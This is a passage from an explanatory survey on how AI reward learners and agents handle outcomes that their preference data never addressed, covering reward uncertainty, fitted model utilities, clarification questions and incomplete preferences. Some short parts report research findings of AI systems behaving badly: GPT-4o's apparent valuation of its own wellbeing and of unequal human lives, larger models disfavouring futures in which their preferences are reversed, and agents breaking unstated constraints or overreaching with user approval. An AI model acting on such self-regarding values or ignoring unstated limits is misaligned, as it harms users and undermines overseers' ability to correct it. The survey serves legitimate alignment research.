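Using the average score is the expectation default, taken over the learner's own uncertainty, and using the lowest score assumes that the unknown is bad. The formula lets a designer choose any point between the two. The variance rule matches the formula when $\beta$ is large or when the scores follow a bell curve. Here, with $\beta = 0.5$, the variance rule gives −13 although no reward model gave less than −5. The same flaw made one of Liampas's planners choose a harm that was certain.

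Hahami and colleagues suggest, for simplicity, using the same $\beta$ here as in the penalty for leaving the reference policy, though they accept that the two values could differ. With a shared $\beta$, a designer would need little pessimism when keeping the model close to the reference policy and more when allowing it to move further away.

They also derive a formula with the signs reversed, $\beta \log E[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the answer in the example a score of 4.8, above the average, because uncertainty now raises an answer's score. So uncertainty alone doesn't make a learner cautious, and a designer who wants caution has to add it.

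The paper has no experiments, and its formula depends on the spread of scores being a good measure of uncertainty. It may not be, because reward models in an ensemble can share mistakes. If all ten start from Llama, for example, they may all overrate "Freedom", and their agreement will make the score look more reliable than it is.

### Do reward models know what they don't know?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two use ensembles, one randomly switches off parts of a single network, and one puts a probability distribution over the weights of the network's last layer.

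The last method represents unaddressed features particularly clearly. Each answer becomes a list of features $z$, and the uncertainty about its score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in each comparison, and $\lambda$ comes from the prior. Take a single feature and set $\lambda$ to 0.01. If 100 comparisons each involve answers that differ by 1 on that feature, $H$ is 100.01 and the uncertainty per unit is about 0.1. If both answers always have the same amount of the feature, the differences are all zero and the uncertainty stays at 10, where it started. Like the prior that Merker and colleagues gave their robot, the method therefore separates ignorance from indifference.

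A learner that uses only its central estimate treats an untested feature as neutral, while one that uses the low end of its range of estimates treats it as bad.

The study tested methods on three sets of human or AI preferences, each containing between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, using language models of up to 32 billion parameters. Methods scored higher for being confident when right and lower for being confident when wrong. No method was consistently the best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that left most of the network unchanged did much better if it had already been trained on about 26 million other comparisons. The gains from using larger models diminished with size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

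Adding a constant to all of an ensemble member's scores doesn't change its comparisons, so two members that agree about every comparison can still appear to disagree widely. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training term that pulls every member's scores towards zero, and notes that developers often overlook this step.

By design, the study measured only the estimates and didn't use them to train an assistant. It also tested them on a standard set of comparisons that people can easily judge. It is still unknown whether such estimates would flag an outcome that nobody has considered.

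### Preferences that nobody set out to train

Researchers can ask a trained assistant to choose between outcomes that its developers never covered. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They had 23 language models choose between pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, much as a learner fits scores to human comparisons.

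A single set of utilities explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle (picking A over B, B over C and C over A). Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because they learn from much the same text. This explanation fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from pretraining, but Christian and colleagues found that the gap between Gemma and Llama over "Love" and "Freedom" tended to widen with model size.

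Some of the fitted values are disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody intended either. Larger models also valued futures less if their own strong preferences had been reversed in them, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't mean current models resist such changes.

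The exchange rates depend on a fitted curve, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, for the utility of $N$ lives. The curve flattens as $N$ grows, so a moderate preference in the choices can produce a large exchange rate. For example, if two countries share $a = 0.5$, a difference of 1.15 between their values of $b$ produces an exchange rate of ten to one.

The models also had to pick A or B and could not answer that they were indifferent, like the people whose preference data records no gaps. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports a case study in which a model could give that answer, and the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. In the paper's own survey experiments, trivial changes in format, such as reversing the order of a rating scale, often moved a model's answers more than the typical difference between countries. If a model is indifferent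 but has to choose, a slight but consistent tendency to favor one option is enough to produce a coherent ranking.

Even a real ranking might have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven newer models choose coherently, with fitted utilities predicting 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund.

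| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the writing, although the other changes show that the models could write better or worse. For the last row, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. These causes affected the work, while the preferences that only the forced choices had revealed did not. The comparison isn't exact, because the harmful causes may have been more extreme. Preferences might also affect something other than effort. A model might always write as well as it can and still favour some countries when allocating aid.

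These results weaken the claim that language models already pursue hidden goals, but the choices still matter. An assistant that has to choose between two outcomes its preference data doesn't address is in much the same position as a model in a forced-choice test, and it may show the same tendency.

Developers sometimes fill gaps in a person's data by asking a language model what that person would want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judgments are consistent. If a model predicts that a woman would pay $30 for a kettle and $20 for a toaster, it should also predict that $10 would make up for swapping the kettle for the toaster. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Some inconsistency might be realistic, since a loss-averse person would also ask for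 more than $10 to part with her kettle. But if a learner fitted one utility function to these answers, the values it got would depend on which questions were asked.

### Written rules for cases nobody foresaw

Developers also describe in words what a model should do when its instructions don't cover a situation. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should lean towards helping when a business's instructions don't mention a user's request, while staying within the spirit of those instructions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ask models to work out what the developer or user most plausibly intended, and to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. Both rules are forms of the expectation default, where "expectation" means what people anticipated.

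The advice changes when a mistake could do serious harm. In its document, Anthropic asks Claude to presume strongly in favour of conventional, expected behaviour. If Claude thinks it should depart from what people want, it should prefer the most cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, over drastic action. The Model Spec tells models that act on a user's behalf to limit side effects, particularly those hard to reverse. These rules are closer to the status quo default, and they partly assume that unknown outcomes are bad. Both companies use different defaults for different cases and leave the model to judge which kind of case it is in.

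Developers teach a model this kind of rule mainly through training, and they can train only on the cases they think of. A model may follow the rule in all of those cases and still fail to recognise that it applies in a new one. Asking a model whether it would be careful is a poor test of this, because stated preferences had little effect on the work in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. A better test would be to put the model in an unfamiliar situation where it could do damage and observe what it does.

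## Can the learner infer or ask instead of using a default?

A default stands in for missing evidence, so a learner that could get the evidence wouldn't need one. It could infer an outcome's value from what it already knows about the person, or ask her. If neither works, it could leave the outcome unranked or put a value on the unknown itself.

### Working out one value from another

De Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. People value many outcomes because of what those outcomes lead to, so a learner that knows some of a person's values can compute others. His formula for the value of an outcome $o$ is

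$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth in itself and the $x_i$ are other outcomes that it affects. After some rearranging, each impact is

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big] \times \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big],$$

which is how much $x$ matters times how much $o$ changes its probability.

Suppose no comparison has ever mentioned the aquarium pump, but the robot does the owner's shopping, which includes good fish food every week. From this it has inferred that keeping the fish alive is worth 40 points to her. Unplugging the pump for an afternoon would lower their chance of survival from 99% to 79%, an impact of 40 × (−0.20) = −8. The quiet would also raise her chance of a nap, which is worth 5 points to her, from 60% to 80%. That adds 1 point, for a combined impact of −7. Unplugging the pump would gain only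 2 points of tidiness, so the robot leaves it alone.

This calculation depends on a correct causal model. If the robot thought the chance of survival would fall only to 97%, the harm would shrink to 0.8 points and the robot would pull the plug. The probabilities must also describe what happens when someone causes the outcome, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. If the owner unplugs the pump only when she changes the water, the robot's records will show that fish do well after the pump has been off. De Font-Reaulx would therefore use probabilities that assume an intervention.

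It's also unclear whether the robot should use its own causal model or the owner's. An owner who thinks the pump only makes bubbles may not mind if someone unplugs it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. Using the robot's model seems right for the pump, because the robot knows more about it, but the same policy would let a robot overrule an owner whose model is better.

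The formula doesn't determine $r(o)$, the value of an outcome in itself. Suppose the robot could replace the fish with mechanical ones that nobody could tell apart from real fish. Everything the owner sees and does would stay the same, so the impacts would be about zero, and her shopping doesn't reveal whether she cares about living fish or only about the sight of them. A robot that sets $r(o)$ to zero is still using the neutral default, but for a smaller part of the outcome's value. For large disasters, $r(o)$ hardly matters, because they would damage so many things people are known to care about. This is why de Font-Reaulx expects a normal attitude to unprecedented catastrophes to be easy to infer. His argument is plausible, but he didn't test it on a learner, and the inconsistent kettle and toaster prices that Ford and colleagues report suggest that language models don't yet do this kind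 of inference reliably.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot that asked about everything it might disturb would overwhelm its user with questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), look for the few questions most worth asking. Their agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know whether it may change. It treats this last group as off-limits until the user gives permission.

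The agent first drops any feature that no optimal plan would change, whatever the user allowed. It then picks its questions by minimax regret, which means keeping the largest possible loss from having asked the wrong thing as small as possible. Suppose the cleaning robot has four plans:

| Plan | Permission needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean around everything | none | 8 |
| Clean behind the aquarium stand | unplug the pump | 10 |
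| Clean under the rug | roll up the rug | 13 |
| Clean the whole alcove | move the lamp and the chair | 20 |

The robot can choose what to ask about without knowing how likely each answer is. If it can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the rug, because that risks losing only 2 points, the difference between 8 and 10. If it asked about the pump instead, the owner might refuse when she would have allowed the rug, and the robot would get 8 points instead of 13. If it can ask about two features, it should ask about the lamp and the chair, because that risks losing 5 points, while any other pair risks losing 12.

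Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated grids, each with ten carpets that the user might want kept clean. The method's questions were always as good as the best ones found by exhaustive search, and it found them in much less time. A simpler method that added features to the question greedily did nearly as well when there were few options, but fell behind when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

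A poorly chosen question wastes the user's time but can't make the agent less safe, because everything it doesn't ask about stays off-limits. In the table, the robot never asks about the pump with either budget, so the status quo default still protects the fish. But the method needs a complete list of features and at least one workable plan that changes nothing forbidden. Zhang, Durfee and Singh address cases where the agent knows of no such plan in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. They look for the fewest questions the agent must ask to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. If none exists and the agent still has to act, it needs a rule other than asking questions.

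In active inverse reward design, the designer answers questions about reward functions instead of permissions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a designer whose flight-booking agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight in training. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the agent had no reason to pick one. The method has her choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the second shows that she dislikes flying at night. The method selects the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the true reward function.

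Liampas extended this method in 2023 by asking each question about several environments at once. With a single environment, his version of the original method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward function. With batches of five or ten environments, the extended method fully identified it after one to six questions. The person answers each question separately for every environment, which makes 10 to 30 answers in total, so their effort falls by less than the number of questions does.

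He also tested what happens when new features keep appearing, as lava did in Lavaland. The agent needed about 40 answers to reach the best behaviour, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. That is encouraging, but all the answers came from a program that had access to the true reward function, and the agent's reward functions already had a weight for each new feature. The test therefore covers features that the data hadn't addressed, but only if someone had already thought of them.

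### When is a question worth asking?

An answer can be informative without changing what the agent does, so the most informative question isn't always the most useful one. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), an assistant asks only if it expects the answer to improve what it does next by enough to justify the trouble of asking.

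Suppose cleaning behind the aquarium stand is worth 10 if the owner doesn't mind the pump being off and −30 if she does, while cleaning around the stand is worth 8. The value of asking depends on how likely the robot thinks it is that she minds:

| Chance that she minds | Best average without asking | Average after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.98 | 0.38 |
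| 5% | 8 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A robot that assumes people don't care about outcomes missing from its preference data will unplug the pump without asking. A robot that is certain such outcomes are bad won't ask either. A robot asks only if its prior gives serious weight to both possibilities, that people don't care about the outcome and that it is bad, so asking can't replace a sensible prior.

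Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of the current user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. It also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. More than 40% of the preferences still went unmet, though some of those failures may have come from poor planning rather than from not knowing the preference. The assistant also relies on a language model to suggest what the user might want, so it has no basis for asking about a preference the model never suggests.

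Ordinary agents ask much less than they should. In the same paper's question-answering test, reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to think, apparently because they used the time to improve their answers. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 computer tasks with part of the instructions removed, and checked whether the agents still did what the full instructions required. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column estimates how often they would have succeeded with answers.

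| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, with answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents rarely ask about a missing constraint because, unlike a missing goal, it doesn't tend to stop them from continuing. In effect, the agents applied the neutral default, treating anything the instructions didn't forbid as allowed. The benchmark did provide tools that broke the unstated constraints, so everyday omissions probably lead to violations less often. But instructions that omit side effects leave the same kind of gap, since an agent can finish its task without asking about them.

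Developers can train agents to weigh these risks. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a controller that chooses between asking, searching, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. It picks the option with the highest value of

$$P(\text{success}) - \lambda \times (\text{interaction cost}) - \eta \times P(\text{unauthorised irreversible action})$$

where $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the size of the penalties. To train it, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every available kind of action at each one. The controller raised the benchmark's overall score by up to 0.0575. But the simulator already contained rules about which irreversible actions needed authorisation. No such rule exists for an outcome nobody has considered, and a robot can't make a spare copy of the aquarium to find out what happens.

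Questions also become less useful as a task progresses. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that a question about the goal loses nearly all its value once an agent is 10% of the way through a task, while a question about inputs stays useful until about halfway. An agent has to ask about a side effect before it happens, so it has to foresee the side effect.

Even a well-timed question may not get a good answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes GPT-5.2 helping a simulated shopper find a dress. The model asked 20 questions, several of them repeats, and the shopper could answer only some. It learned much faster once it described specific dresses, because the descriptions helped her form preferences about features she hadn't been able to judge before. A robot could describe a new outcome to its owner in the same way, but the owner's answer might depend on how the robot worded the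 description, as people's choices between the disease programmes depended on wording.

People may also approve things too readily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an AI agent and set most of them to "ask". When the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, but a robot that asks "May I unplug this?" can't assume that someone who quickly says yes has thought about the fish.

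### Leaving outcomes unranked

An owner who can't answer a question may have no preference to report. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) includes a task in which one resident's comparison between two apartments is missing and the right response is to ask for it. Asking works if the resident has a preference and hasn't stated it. If her preferences are incomplete, then for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good, and asking again about those pairs won't help.

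The windowsill offer in the opening section is a small-improvement test, which distinguishes such a gap from indifference. If the owner had been indifferent, they would have preferred the option with the small bonus.

A learner can represent a gap by keeping several utility functions and ranking one option above another only if all of them agree. Suppose the owner is torn between two ways of weighing a clean floor against calm fish:

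| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Spotless floor, fish in a bucket | 12 | 5 |
| The same, with the windowsill wiped | 13 | 6 |
| Dusty floor, fish undisturbed | 8 | 9 |

Wiping the windowsill improves the first option under both utilities, but the improved option is still unranked against the dusty floor. This bonus would have to be worth more than 4 points to settle the choice, so a learner could measure the gap by raising the bonus until the owner prefers one option. A learner that had recorded a tie would predict that a single point is enough.

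The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent that has them by offering it a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. For example, an agent that accepts any swap between unranked options could trade the spotless floor and wiped windowsill for the dusty floor, then trade that for the spotless floor alone. Bewley's inertia rule prevents this kind of loss.

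A looser rule than Bewley's also prevents this. The agent may swap between unranked options, but it never accepts an option that is worse under every utility than one it has already given up. It would then accept the dusty floor and refuse the second swap. The agent could also pick one of the utilities and maximise it, but then its preferences would be complete. So an agent can avoid this trap without ranking everything, which supports the view of Tan and colleagues that a rational agent doesn't have to follow expected utility theory.

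Avoiding exploitation doesn't determine what the robot should do with the fish, though. If it hasn't given anything up yet, the looser rule allows it to move them into a bucket or leave them where they are. It could pick at random, leave things alone or let the owner decide, but each of these is a default.

### A value for what nobody has imagined

Inferring, asking and ranking all require someone to have thought of the outcome. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, drop this requirement by adding "none of the above" to the list of possible consequences. If a robot has two mops and each can leave the floor clean or streaky, there are four possible combinations of results. With the extra entry there are nine, and five of them include something nobody has listed.

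The theory assigns "none of the above" a probability and a utility, and derives both from a person's choices. This is possible because anyone can check afterwards whether a consequence was on the list, so people can bet on it. Suppose the owner values a certain 5 points as much as a ticket that pays 100 points if the new ultrasonic mop does something unlisted. She then gives such an event a probability of 5%. To find its utility, the learner can ask what she would accept in its place. Suppose she would rather have a flooded kitchen, worth −15, than whatever the unlisted effect turns out to be, but would rather have the unlisted effect than lose her fish, worth −40. The utility of the unlisted effect is then between −40 and −15.

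This utility plays the same role as Halpern and colleagues' $v^*$, the value of running into something unforeseeable, but the person's attitude determines it. Karni and Vierø describe a low value as fear of the unknown and a high one as excitement about it. Neither is evidence about what the mop will do, so a robot that measures its owner's attitude still depends on a default value, although that value is now hers.

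A single number may not describe the owner's attitude to unlisted outcomes. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, points out that the 2017 version of the theory gives the unknown the same utility whatever the person does. People may reasonably expect good surprises from AI in radiology and bad ones from AI in warfare. Suppose the new mop is worth 6 on what the owner knows but has a 5% chance of an unlisted outcome, and she keeps her old mop, which is worth 5. Her choice makes sense only if the unknown is worth less than −14. She also switches from a fish food worth 5.8 to a new one worth 6, with the same 5% chance of something unlisted. That makes sense only if the unknown is worth more than 2. No single number fits both choices, so a learner that assumes one will treat her as irrational.

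Vierø therefore allows several unknowns, such as "something good" and "something terrible". This describes people better but makes it harder to learn from them. Nobody can settle a bet on one of these unknowns, because anyone can verify that an unlisted consequence occurred, but only the owner knows which kind of surprise she had in mind.

When a surprise does happen, the learner has to revise its beliefs. Karni and Vierø's rule for this, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old events unchanged. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) expresses it as a formula, which in simpler notation is

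$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(E)}{P_{\text{after}}(F)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(E)}{P_{\text{before}}(F)}$$

where $E$ and $F$ are any two events that the person already knew about, and the labels refer to her probabilities before and after the discovery. Suppose the robot thought the new mop had a 57% chance of leaving the floor clean, a 38% chance of leaving it streaky and a 5% chance of doing something unlisted. It then discovers that the mop's vibrations can harm fish, and gives that a probability of 10%. If it keeps 5% for further surprises, the remaining 85% splits in the old ratio, into 51% and 34%.

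The rule fixes that ratio but not the 10% or the 5% themselves. Karni and Vierø note that a discovery can make people feel less ignorant, as when explorers filled in the map, or more ignorant, as when physicists discovered relativity. The rule also doesn't determine how bad harm to the fish would be. Now that the robot can name the outcome, it can try to infer the outcome's value or ask the owner, but it needs a default if it has to mop the floor before she replies.
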